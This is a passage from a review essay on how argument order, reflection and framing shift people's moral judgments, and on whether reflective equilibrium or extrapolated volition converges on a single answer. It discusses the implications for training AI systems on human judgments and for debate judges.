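| Lure a shark away from five swimmers and towards one | 55% | 16% |
| Kill a fellow hostage so that the others can escape | 55% | 16% |
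| Divert poisonous gas from five workers to one | 56% | 20% |
| Average | 49% | 14% |

Fifty-four percent of participants reversed at least one of their six judgments. People who crossed the midpoint of the scale moved by 3.6 points on average, so most of them had not merely wavered around the middle. Judgments of the gas dilemma, which has the same structure as the switch case, were the least stable, while judgments of the footbridge case were among the most stable. Order also affects judgments of the switch case more than those of the footbridge case, so the less stable judgments may also be the ones more sensitive to order.

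Unusually hard dilemmas don't seem to explain why judgments changed between the two sessions. The average correlation between sessions was again 0.66, which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found was not unusual compared with published figures for moral questionnaires. They call the comparison limited because the other studies used different scales and longer delays.

Some people may have changed their answers because they had found a better reason. Such changes should last, but among the 241 participants who returned for a third session, those who had reversed a judgment were more likely than others to reverse it again (odds ratio 4.9). About 16% said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind on at least one, and they made only 19% of the reversals between the first two sessions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that reasons explain few of the changes, though they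 warn that people often misreport why they changed their minds. We would also expect repeated reversals from someone who sees good reasons on both sides of a dilemma and can't decide.

### Ten rounds of kidney choices

Developers sometimes train AI systems on people's answers to moral surveys, and almost all of these surveys ask each question only once. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether one answer is enough. Online participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained and time spent waiting. Participants made 60 choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six choices appeared in every session, with the patients and their features rearranged to make the repetition less noticeable.

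In the larger of two studies, with 52 people, participants gave their usual answer to the three easy choices at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial ones they gave it 86% to 88% of the time. Only five people answered all six consistently. In the smaller study, with 19 people, the one choice that proved controversial had a figure of 90%. (The paper's abstract gives a slightly wider range, with departures from the usual answer in 10% to 18% of cases.)

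These figures are on a different scale from the 14% in the dilemma study, which compares two answers from the same person. Someone who gives her usual answer with probability p gives different answers on two occasions with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 24% when p is 0.86. Some participants never wavered, and accounting for such differences between people lowers the average to about 20%. Participants would therefore answer a hard kidney choice differently in two sessions about one time in five, roughly the rate for the gas dilemma.

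Haste doesn't explain the changes, since people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. The researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used the weights to score the patients. People were less consistent when the two scores were close. Boerstler and colleagues point out that this is awkward for AI training, because close choices reveal most about where a person draws the line. Some participants may have been indifferent between two similar patients and picked either, which is a consistent way to decide, though the choice would matter to the patients.

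The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models of the same person's sessions agreed 80% of the time on average, and models of different people agreed 73% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues find this small difference surprising. Part of the explanation may be that they fitted the models in the same-person comparison to one session each, but the models in the different-person comparison to all of a person's sessions. Models fitted to a single session disagree more, even when the person is consistent. Models of simulated participants who followed a fixed rule agreed only 89% of the time.

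Wavering of this kind also complicates tests of argument order. If a judge reads two speeches about the car ban in one order, then reads them in the other order a week later and changes her verdict, she might have changed it anyway. An experimenter needs a second group of judges who read the speeches in the same order both times. The difference in how often the two groups change their verdicts shows how much order contributes.

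### Lists of reasons and two minutes to think

In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) asked people to choose between two options in a moral dilemma, showed them reasons for the option they had chosen, for the other option, or for both, and then let them choose again. People who read only opposing reasons changed their decision more often than people who read only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small. Whichever reasons they read, people were more likely to keep their decision than to change it. Their first decision predicted their final one much better than their ratings of the reasons did.

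In *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*, Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2019) repeated the design with 3,001 Americans and policy issues that are not constantly in the news, such as fracking and the gold standard. They took eight reasons for each side from interest groups and popular websites. People again kept their positions more often than they changed them, whichever reasons they read.

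These results don't show that people ignore reasons. Someone who has already considered the main arguments has little reason to change her decision after reading a list of them. Also, nobody answered the participants' own objections, as a debater would. The studies still suggest that a developer shouldn't expect a balanced set of arguments to change many judges' decisions.

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) had a more encouraging result with the siblings in the cabin. They gave people a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong, and had some participants reflect for two minutes before judging. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only among people who had time to reflect.

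The result has not held up in replications. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) describes two preregistered replications with Czech students. Among 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the two-minute delay made a difference, alone or together. Among 717 others, the strength of the argument had a very small effect, which was no larger after the delay. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, a page in a database of replications, lists two more failed replications. It describes only one, which repeated a different experiment from the original paper, in which people solved trick questions before judging dilemmas. That failure therefore provides little evidence about the two-minute delay.

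What people think about may affect their moral judgments more than how long they think. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) compared people who thought about their reasons with people who thought about their intuitions or answered intuitively. In three experiments, thinking about reasons made judgments depend more on moral norms, such as a rule against killing. It had no reproducible effect on how much people cared about consequences, and the time people took did not explain the result.

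Many psychologists have expected reflection to make people more willing to sacrifice one person for several, but this result suggests the opposite. It fits the 2015 survey of academics, in which people told to reflect saw more difference between the switch and push cases. The result also makes the reflective verdict harder to define, since a developer who tells judges to think about their reasons may get different verdicts from one who tells them to think about their intuitions.

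### When mixed evidence strengthens an opinion

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing, and each reported that its view had become stronger. Psychologists call the first result *biased assimilation* and the second *polarisation*.

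Polarisation is clearly a mistake, but trusting the study that fits one's view more than the other may not be. Suppose a judge thinks it 80% likely that the car ban won't hurt shops, then reads one study that found no harm and one that found harm. She gives each a 60% chance of being sound. She assumes that a sound study reports the truth and that a flawed one is equally likely to report either result. This pair of findings is then equally probable whether or not the ban hurts shops (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16), so by Bayes' rule she should stay at 80%. She should also still think the study that found no harm 60% likely to be sound, but the other only 15% likely.

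She can therefore rate the study that contradicts her much lower and still be reasoning correctly. She would go wrong only if she then became more confident that the ban is harmless, because she would be using her opinion to discredit one study and then counting the other as new evidence for that opinion.

Polarisation has been harder to reproduce than biased assimilation. Stanley and colleagues cite three papers from the 1990s that failed to find it, and note that the experiments that did find it used heated topics such as the death penalty, gun control and affirmative action. In their own studies, which used calmer topics, people who kept their position often became more confident in it after reading reasons for both sides. But this group excludes people who lost enough confidence to switch, so its average probably overstates how much the reasons strengthened people's views.

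In the same study, people also rated the reasons for their own side more highly, even after the analysis controlled for how much they already knew and whether each reason was new to them. This rules out the simplest explanation that doesn't involve bias, which is that people had already heard the reasons and accepted them on their merits. But people's values may have led them both to choose a side and to find its reasons convincing, in which case the ratings don't prove bias.

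### Evidence that shifts towards the verdict

People who start with no opinion can still end up with a distorted view of the arguments. In a *coherence shift*, their ratings of the arguments move to fit the verdict they are forming. Simon, Pham and colleagues (2004) studied this with college students and a complex legal case with many conflicting arguments. The students rated their agreement with each argument on its own before they saw the case and again after working on it, in some conditions as the judge who had to decide it. Their later ratings were more consistent with each other, with agreement rising for one side's arguments and falling for the other's. This happened even when the students were told to delay their decision.

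After choosing between two options, people tend to rate the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower than before. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether this shift helps people feel better about a choice they have made or is part of choosing (Lee and Holyoak, 2024). A shift that comes before any decision supports the second view. Such a shift may also explain why Engel and colleagues' participants showed the same recency effect whether or not they had to state a provisional opinion midway, since those who stated nothing may have been forming an opinion anyway.

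This process could magnify a small difference. In an invented example, a judge rates the case for the car ban at 0.60 and the case against it at 0.50, so she leans towards the ban by 0.10. She then raises her rating of the favoured side by half that lean, to 0.65, and lowers the other by the same amount, to 0.45, which doubles her lean to 0.20.

| Round | Case for the ban | Case against | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
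| Start | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

If her two starting ratings had been swapped, she would have become just as sure that the ban was wrong. She hears no new argument in either case. Real judges are unlikely to go this far, because the content of the arguments limits how much they can reinterpret them. But if the first speaker had given her that initial lean of 0.10, a coherence shift could turn an order effect into an opinion that seems well supported, and she would find it hard to notice the change.

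Some of this re-rating may be reasonable. An argument can look strong in isolation and weak once the details of a case are known, and reflective equilibrium also involves revising opinions until they fit together. Re-rating is reasonable when the person has a reason for each revision. Two sets of ratings can't show whether the students had such reasons, so an experimenter would need to ask them what had changed their minds. However, the choice-blindness studies show that such answers can prove little.

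### Minutes of reflection and years of it

A reflective verdict is supposed to follow ample time to think, but Paxton and colleagues gave people two minutes. Participants in the dilemma study had two weeks between the first session and the last, but nobody gave them arguments to consider. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest having people read arguments against their own judgments between sessions, which would come closer to the reflection that philosophers recommend.

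The choice of participants and questions also limits the conclusions. Almost all the participants in the dilemma study lived in Britain, most of those in the kidney study were in the United States, and none had anything at stake. Boerstler and colleagues accept that doctors or kidney patients might answer differently. Some of the wavering may also be measurement error, if people don't take hypothetical cases about sharks and hostages seriously enough to answer as they would in life. A debate judge who spends an hour on a real policy might give more stable answers.

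Longer reflection might reduce some of these problems more than others. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that people's overall pattern of answers was fairly stable even though individual answers often changed, and they suggest that most passing influences average out over several dilemmas. A person who returned to one question on many days might benefit in the same way. But more time would not necessarily correct a coherence shift, because she might return each time to arguments she had already re-rated to suit her verdict.

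Teaching comes closer than a laboratory session to the long reflection that theorists have in mind. In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) found that people change their minds on moral questions when they study philosophy. This makes it less likely that the small effects of a list of reasons reflect a fixed limit on what argument can do. But a teacher chooses the readings and their order, and a different course might have changed the same people's views in another direction. An experimenter could test the effect of order by teaching the same material in different orders to different groups and comparing their verdicts months later.

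## Whether reflection has a single end point

A student might have finished a philosophy course with different views if she had done the readings in a different order. If she goes on studying for decades, the difference may fade or last. If it lasts, more than one answer could count as her reflective verdict, which is the target that Irving and Askell set for AI systems.

### Arguments as operations

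Call everything that affects how a person responds to arguments, including her beliefs, values and memories, her *state*, s. An argument A is then an operation that turns one state into another, A(s). If she hears A and then B, she ends in the state B(A(s)). In the reverse order she ends in A(B(s)). The two arguments *commute* if

B(A(s)) = A(B(s)) for every state s

Reflection is path-dependent if, from the same starting state, different orders of the same arguments lead to different end states.

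If every pair of arguments commutes, order never matters. Ten arguments have more than 3.6 million possible orders, but we can turn any order into any other by repeatedly swapping two neighbours, and no swap changes the result. If some pairs don't commute, different orders may lead to different end states but the same verdict. Someone who ends up 80% confident that the car ban is right and someone who ends up 68% confident may both vote for it.

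A person who updates by Bayes' rule ends up with the same beliefs if she learns the same facts in a different order, provided that she retains those facts and doesn't change her mind about how likely each would be if a given hypothesis were true. In the simplest case, each piece of evidence adds a fixed weight to the logarithm of her odds, so the order doesn't affect the total.

If a person forgets some of the arguments she has heard, their order can affect her conclusion. Suppose three arguments have weights of +3, −2 and −2, and she adds up only the last two she heard. She ends at −4 if the +3 came first and at +1 if it came last. If she remembered all three, she would end at −1 in any order.

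Rereading by itself is less harmful. If a person rereads every argument and mistakenly counts each one twice, she becomes overconfident, but the order she read them in still doesn't matter. Order does matter if she rereads only the arguments for her current view, because the arguments she read first then determine which ones she counts twice.

Reinterpretation is harder to avoid. When people interpret later arguments in light of earlier ones, the weight they give each argument depends on what they believe when they hear it. If she does this with B, the weights are no longer fixed.

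An argument may replace an opinion instead of shifting it. If one economist persuades someone that there is a 30% chance of shops losing money, another persuades her that it is 60%, and she adopts each figure in turn, she ends with the one she heard last. Under Richard Jeffrey's extension of Bayes' rule to uncertain evidence, order matters in this way when the evidence is given as new probabilities, but not when it is given as a factor by which to multiply the odds.

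### A judge with two end points

In an invented example, a judge's view of the car ban runs from −10 (firmly against) to +10 (firmly for), and she starts at 0. The speech for the ban moves her up by 3, and the stronger speech against it moves her down by 6. When she reflects, she repeatedly doubles her lean until she reaches one end of the scale, which is a crude version of a coherence shift.

| What the judge does | After the first speech | After reflecting | After the second speech | After reflecting |
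|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hears the case for the ban first | +3 | +10 | +4 | +10 |
| Hears the case against it first | −6 | −10 | −7 | −10 |
| Hears both before reflecting | +3 or −6 | n/a | −3 | −10 |

She has two stable end points, and the speech she hears first determines which one she reaches, even though one speech is twice as strong as the other. Hearing the speeches again won't move her to the other end point. If she is at +10, the speech against the ban only lowers her to +4, and further reflection takes her back up.

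The speeches have the same combined effect in either order, because adding 3 and subtracting 6 gives −3 both ways. Their order affects her end point only because she reflects between them. More time to think after the first speech would only make her more certain, but if she waits to reflect until she has heard both, she reaches the same end point in either order.

Stronger speeches would reverse the order effect. If each had a strength of 12, the second would move her from +10 to −2, or from −10 to +2, so the last speaker would always win. The same judge would therefore show primacy with moderate arguments and recency with very strong ones.

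A process whose result depends on the order of its steps may also have no end point. In the belief-adjustment model, an argument against a belief counts for more when the belief is strong. If someone keeps hearing two opposing arguments of strength 0.6 in turn, her belief will end up swinging between about 0.29 and 0.71, wherever it started.

### Simulating reflective equilibrium

Critics have long argued that the method of reflective equilibrium could end in different places, a possibility that Rawls set aside. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns the method into a computer model that can be used to test whether it does.

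The model represents a topic as a list of sentences and their negations, with fixed rules about which sentences imply which. A simulated person has *commitments*, the sentences she accepts, and a *theory*, a consistent set of principles from the same list. The model scores each combination on three measures. *Account* is high when the theory implies the commitments and little else. *Systematicity* is high when a few principles imply many sentences. *Faithfulness* is high when she keeps her initial commitments, and adding new ones costs nothing. The overall score is

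Z = a × account + b × systematicity + c × faithfulness

where the weights a, b and c add up to 1.

The simulated person first picks the theory that scores highest with her current commitments. She then picks the commitments that score highest with that theory, and she repeats the two steps until nothing changes. No step can lower the score, and the number of possible states is finite, so the process always stops. It can stop short of the best possible score because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments. Beisbart and colleagues call the result a *full* equilibrium when the score is the best possible and the theory implies exactly her commitments.

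The examples use seven sentences and weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. Sentences 1 and 2 therefore serve as rival principles. A person who starts by accepting 2, 3, 4 and 5 contradicts herself and resolves this by dropping 2 and adopting 1.

A person who starts by accepting 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 is consistent, but the two principles suit her equally well, so the computer picks one at random. Depending on the choice, she ends up accepting 4 and rejecting 6, or the reverse. Both outcomes are full equilibria with the best possible score. If she had started by rejecting 6, there would have been no tie, and she would have ended with principle 1.

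Beisbart and colleagues also tried 500 random sets of initial commitments on the same seven sentences. The process reached the best possible score in 95% of cases, and 75% of those were full equilibria. When they randomly varied the weights in their own examples, the figures were 88% and 65%.

This model captures only one kind of path dependence. The simulated person has all her commitments from the start and never meets a new argument, so her path can vary only at a tie. But an order effect before reflection starts, such as the one in the trolley experiments, would give people different initial commitments. So it matters whether people with different initial commitments reach the same end point.

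Andreas Freivogel tested this with the same model in 2023. He generated 13,000 random topics, each with seven sentences and five to eight arguments connecting them, and ran the model on each topic from two random starting points. He chose weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 because he had found in a search that they often led to full equilibria, and he analysed only the runs that reached one.

| Result | Number | Share |
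|---|---|---|
| Starting points that led to a full equilibrium | 13,621 of 26,000 | 52% |
| Of these, starting points with only one possible full equilibrium | 10,440 of 13,621 | 77% |
| Pairs in which both people reached the same one, when each had only one | 648 of 2,444 | 27% |

Nearly a quarter of the successful starting points could lead to more than one full equilibrium. Even when each starting point could lead to only one, two people with different starting points usually reached different equilibria.

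They did end up somewhat closer. Freivogel calls two sets of commitments compatible if a person could hold both without contradiction. Only 7% of the starting pairs were compatible, compared with 31% of the equilibrium pairs. Part of this rise comes from people removing their own contradictions, because a pair counts as incompatible if either member contradicts herself, and nobody in equilibrium does. But 17% of the pairs that started out compatible ended up incompatible. In these cases, any theory that covered both people's commitments was so unsystematic that each of them preferred a simpler one.

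Freivogel also examined the "anything goes" objection that reflective equilibrium could justify any view. For each of 30 topics, he started from all 2,186 possible sets of initial commitments, since a person can accept, reject or leave open each of the seven sentences (3⁷ = 2,187, minus the empty set). A median of 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but the median number of different equilibria was only 22, so reflection eliminated most positions. In every topic, however, each sentence appeared in at least one equilibrium and its negation in another, so no conclusion held regardless of the starting point.

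These runs probably exaggerate how far apart real people begin, because people don't choose their moral commitments at random. They probably understate the number of ties, because a real moral question involves far more than seven sentences. Freivogel attributes the gain in agreement mainly to systematicity, which limits the theories a person will consider. Further runs with higher and lower weights on systematicity supported this. But he set that weight himself, so the amount of convergence depends partly on how much one thinks simple principles should count.

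The choice of model matters too. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model in which every individual is certain to reach an equilibrium, and found it surprisingly hard for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compared the 2021 model with three variants and concluded that the right model to use depends on the context.

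### Learning what other lives are like

Some philosophers define what is good for a person as what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. Peter Railton proposed a well-known version in 1986. To choose between life as a monk and life as a nightclub owner, a person would have to know what each is like, and a description may not be enough to tell her.

David Sobel argued in 1994 that a person cannot neutrally gather knowledge of what different lives are like. If she lives them one after another, each affects how she experiences the next. A former nightclub owner who enters a monastery learns what it is like to be a monk who used to own a nightclub, which may be quite different from being a monk who has known nothing else. Sobel also considered giving her amnesia between lives and restoring all her memories at the end. She would then have to absorb many incompatible lives at once,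 and it is unclear why her opinion afterwards should settle what is good for the person she was at the start.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that people take in information from a perspective that depends on their character, and that no single perspective may allow someone to appreciate every life. A person who wants to appreciate all of them may have to change several times, and the order of the changes can affect who she becomes. Rosati doubts that the resulting person's preferences have authority over the original person.

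Each life a person lives can affect her character, and nothing guarantees that living the same lives in a different order would leave her the same person. This objection is less serious for the car ban than for choosing a whole life, because the relevant experiences are fewer and people can describe many of them. But a judge who spends a week with a carer who drives to her patients, and then a week with the parents of an asthmatic child, might still reach a different view than if she had visited them in the reverse order.

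### Choosing a way to reflect

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith extended this worry from the order in which people learn things to the choice of reflection procedure. He was writing about *idealizing subjectivism*, the view that something is valuable for a person because she would value it after some process of improvement. He found the view attractive because it allows people to be wrong about their own values without requiring moral facts that exist independently of anyone.

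He compares people with an imaginary robot that has "maximise paperclips" written into its program. Its designers could make it better informed and check that its goal had not changed. People have no such written goal, only a jumble of desires, intuitions and habits that idealization is supposed to turn into a coherent set of values. On this view, a person's true values are whatever the right idealization procedure produces, so nobody can test a procedure by asking whether it preserves them.

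Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Before reading it, she may see the book as brainwashing, but afterwards she would think it had helped her see the truth. Carlsmith sees no neutral standpoint from which to say which view is correct.

He considers three ways of choosing the procedure and finds problems with each. One is to look for a procedure that is best for everyone, and full information is the most promising candidate. But facts alone may not tell a person how to resolve a conflict between two things she values for their own sake. And a fully informed being might be so unlike her that she couldn't tell whether it had seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

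Another option is to use the procedure she already favours. She may be undecided about that too, or her preference may depend on what she had for breakfast or which books she read first. It also exempts her present opinion about how to reflect from revision, while everything else she believes remains open to it.

The remaining option is for a person to use the procedure she would favour after idealization. But the answer depends on which idealization she uses, so the argument is circular, as if a committee tried to choose a voting system by using the best voting system. Requiring that people endorse a procedure after going through it doesn't help much, because someone brainwashed into loving paperclips could easily regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

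The same doubt applies to the weight Freivogel gives to systematicity. Carlsmith notes that scientists may have good reason to prefer simple theories if the truth about nature tends to be simple. That reason doesn't apply to ethics if there is no independent truth about values. People who believe in independent moral truth can in principle avoid this difficulty by favouring whichever procedure best tracks that truth, but they still have to find out which one does.

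### How far extrapolated wishes agree

The goal that *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed for a very powerful AI system faces the same difficulty on a larger scale. The system would act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. In Yudkowsky's simplest illustration, Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his *volition*, in this sense of the word, is box B.

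Most questions are more complicated than Fred's, and Yudkowsky names three things that can make an extrapolation unreliable. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is, *muddle* is how much a person's wishes contradict themselves, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. He proposes that where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, the system should leave options open and wait for humanity to decide.

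He also wants the system to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there were an 80% chance that people in the distant future will value cheesecake highly for reasons we can't grasp, he thinks that would be a poor reason to make people eat cheesecake now but a good reason to stop anyone destroying it. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, limits the system to wishes that most people would predictably share after extrapolation. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips.

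One reply to the problem of several end points is that people may still agree on a core of judgments after reflection. Carlsmith accepts something similar for a single person. He doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would want to spend their resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, so he would be making a mistake if he did either, whichever of them he trusted.

Freivogel's results suggest that such a core depends on people's starting points having something in common. When he did not require this, none of his seven sentences survived in every equilibrium. Human beings share much of their psychology, so a core is plausible, but they are likely to agree most on matters that nobody needs to debate. For example, people who agree that cruelty is wrong and that children should breathe clean air still disagree about the car ban.

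The order in which a system extrapolates and combines people's wishes may matter too. A commenter in the forum thread *CEV* argued that the further anyone extrapolates wishes, the harder it is to make them cohere, and that it would be better to combine them first. Suppose three people have leans of +1, +1 and −5 on the car ban, and each reflects in the same way as the judge with two end points. If they reflect separately, they reach +10, +10 and −10, which average +3.3, in favour of the ban. If they average their leans first, they start at −1 and reflection takes them to −10, which reverses the decision.

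### Several acceptable end points

Yudkowsky accepts that different starting methods may lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard. This doesn't trouble him as long as the future is a good one to live in. He adds that small accidents, such as a bird singing outside a programmer's window, already have large effects on history. Freivogel likewise concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify more than one outlook.

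This position is reasonable when the end points differ in detail, for example on whether the ban should cover twenty streets or thirty. But if one end point supports the ban and another opposes it, the person has no single reflective verdict on that question. Each verdict may still be better than her present opinion, but she can't say that one is her real view and the other a mistake.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests that someone who meets a person with a different equilibrium should find out why they differ and ask whether the other person's starting judgments were correct. Sometimes the source will be a real difference in values. But if the only source is that one of them read the push case first, neither has reason to think her own order was better, and both have reason to reconsider.

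The judge with two end points could do the same. If she noticed that she had made up her mind after one speech, she could set her conclusion aside and weigh both speeches together, which would bring her to −10 from either end point. The rule "hear both sides before deciding" can be justified without relying on anyone's views about cars. Reasons of this kind can rule out bad procedures without identifying the best one. As Carlsmith points out, people who can't agree on the best voting system may still all reject one that leaves everybody worse off.

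Someone might trust reflection even without knowing whether it converges. If it does, she gains by following it, and if it doesn't, she seems to lose nothing because every outcome is equally good. A reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that this works only for people whose values are still unformed. A person with firm convictions could give up something she cares about for an arbitrary result.

Carlsmith concludes that a person should treat her possible idealized selves as advisers and decide how much to trust each of them. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, even if every idealization procedure led to it.

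## Methods for reducing order and framing effects

Psychologists have tried many ways to reduce order and framing effects besides hearing both sides before deciding, and most take only minutes. Several reduce one effect but not others, and some make the problem worse when people apply them too eagerly or too late.

### Considering the opposite

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) found, in two experiments with 150 participants in all, that telling people to consider the opposite corrected bias more than telling them to be fair. In one experiment, people read new evidence on a social issue, the situation in which Lord and Lepper had found biased assimilation five years earlier. The researchers told some of them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced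 the opposite result. The other experiment dealt with how people check a first impression of someone's personality.

People who already believe they are being fair have nothing to change when told to be fair. A specific question gives them a test they might fail. For example, a judge who likes a car ban and has just read a survey of forty shops that did well after a similar ban can ask whether she would have trusted the same survey if it had shown losses.

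A version of this method also reduces anchoring effects. If an anchor makes people recall facts that fit it, as the selective accessibility theory holds, then asking for facts that don't fit should weaken it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested this on 60 car mechanics and dealers in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000). An experimenter posing as a customer brought in a ten-year-old Opel with a dent and asked whether it was worth repairing. He said he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 German marks, or in other cases 5,000. Half of the experts then gave their own estimate. With the other half, he first said that a friend thought the figure was too low (for 2,800) or too high (for 5,000), and asked for arguments against it.

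| | Estimate after hearing 5,000 | Estimate after hearing 2,800 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons requested | 3,563 | 2,520 | 1,043 |
| Reasons against the figure requested | 3,130 | 2,783 | 347 |

Asking for reasons reduced the gap by two-thirds, but with 15 experts in each group, the true reduction could be much smaller or larger. Politeness might explain why experts stayed close to the high figure until the customer invited criticism. It can't explain why the low figure also lost some of its influence, since it isn't impolite to tell a customer that his car is worth more than he thought. A more serious problem is that the experimenter also passed on a friend's opinion, which could have moved the estimates by itself.

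In their other experiment, the researchers asked 31 students how likely it was that Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and that Oskar Lafontaine would be a candidate. Before answering, the students compared each probability with 20% or 80%, which they believed a random device had picked. Some then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and some listed none. The table gives the average answers in standard deviations above or below the mean.

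| Number considered first | No arguments | Arguments that it would happen | Arguments that it wouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.37 | 0.89 | −0.26 |
| 20% | −0.39 | 0.12 | −0.67 |

When students listed no arguments, answers were 0.76 higher after 80% than after 20%. When they argued against the number they had seen, the difference reversed, with answers averaging −0.26 after 80% and 0.12 after 20%. Listing arguments moved answers in the direction of the arguments whichever number students had seen, and Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found no sign that it changed the strength of the anchor itself.

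On this evidence, considering the opposite adds a push in the other direction rather than removing the anchor, and the two may not be equally strong. If Alice proposes a fine of €500 and that is the right amount, a judge who lists reasons against it will probably end up further from the right answer. The paper concedes in a footnote that people may correct for an influence that does not exist.

### Asking for too many reasons

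A conscientious judge might try to think of as many counter-arguments as she can. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) shows why this can fail. The paper is about *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think, once an event's outcome is known, that it was likely all along. In one experiment, 79 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Students who didn't know who had won gave each side about a 48% chance of winning. Those who knew the winner said they would have given that side 58%.

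Other students learned who had won and then listed ways the other side could have won. Those who listed two gave the actual winner 54%, which was not reliably lower than 58%. Those asked for ten gave it 68%, so asking for ten roughly doubled the bias. They rated the task's difficulty 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 3 for the students who listed two, and they listed fewer than nine ways on average. Sanna and colleagues think these students took the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many ways the war could have gone differently.

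In a follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed 4 or 12 thoughts about how a football game or the 2000 American presidential election might have turned out. Listing 12 thoughts again increased the bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty of listing them to their own lack of knowledge. They were right to do so, because a student who runs out of ideas about a war in Nepal learns mainly how much she knows about Nepal and very little about the war.

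The car experts did better, perhaps because nobody told them how many arguments to give. They gave between one and three on average and, when the figure was high, those who gave more tended to offer lower estimates. A developer who wants judges to consider the opposite should therefore ask for two or three reasons, though the war experiment suggests that asking for so few may have little effect.

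### Expecting to justify a verdict

Another method is *accountability*, meaning that people expect to justify their views to someone else. In 1983 Philip Tetlock had people judge a criminal case in which the evidence for guilt came either before or after the evidence for innocence. People who didn't expect to explain themselves gave more weight to whatever they had read first. People told before reading that they would have to justify their verdict showed no primacy effect and remembered more of the evidence. Telling people only after they had read everything didn't help. Accountability seems to work by making people read more carefully, since they rarely reinterpret evidence once they have interpreted it.

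In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their opinions on four issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some answered anonymously. The rest expected to defend their opinions to another participant, who was a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they didn't know. People wrote down their thoughts either before or after stating a position. The researchers scored the complexity of those thoughts from 1 to 7, where 1 meant seeing a single consideration, 3 meant recognising at least two perspectives and 7 meant connecting several considerations in detail.

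| Whom people expected to answer to | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Being accountable to a stranger made people's thinking more complex if they had not yet committed to a position and less complex if they had. Tetlock and colleagues call the first response *preemptive self-criticism*, because people try to anticipate objections, and the second *defensive bolstering*, because they look for reasons why they are right. Even the highest average complexity score, 2.05, was below the level that indicates clear recognition of both sides.

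Anonymous people thought in equally complex ways before and after taking a position, so taking a position did no harm on its own. This may be why Engel and colleagues' participants, who stated a leaning midway through the evidence, showed the same recency effect as the others. A debate judge who has to defend her running scores to the developer might behave differently.

People who knew their audience's views tended to adopt them. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores were more liberal, people who answered anonymously averaged 4.80, those who expected to meet a liberal averaged 5.49, and those who expected to meet a conservative averaged 4.37. They shifted only when they had written down their thoughts first, so they had probably tried to see the issue as the other person would. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which having to account for their decisions sometimes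 led advertising agency staff to emphasise information that their colleagues and clients would accept over accurate information. Judges who can guess which verdict a developer hopes for may do the same.

More careful thought can also lead people to use information that they should ignore. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, had students predict the grades of Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some also read irrelevant details, such as how often he played tennis. These details made the predictions more moderate, a mistake known as the *dilution effect*, especially among students who expected to justify their answers. These students also made better use of added information that was relevant. They considered more information without getting better at telling what mattered, which would help a debater who wants to weaken a strong argument by adding irrelevant details.

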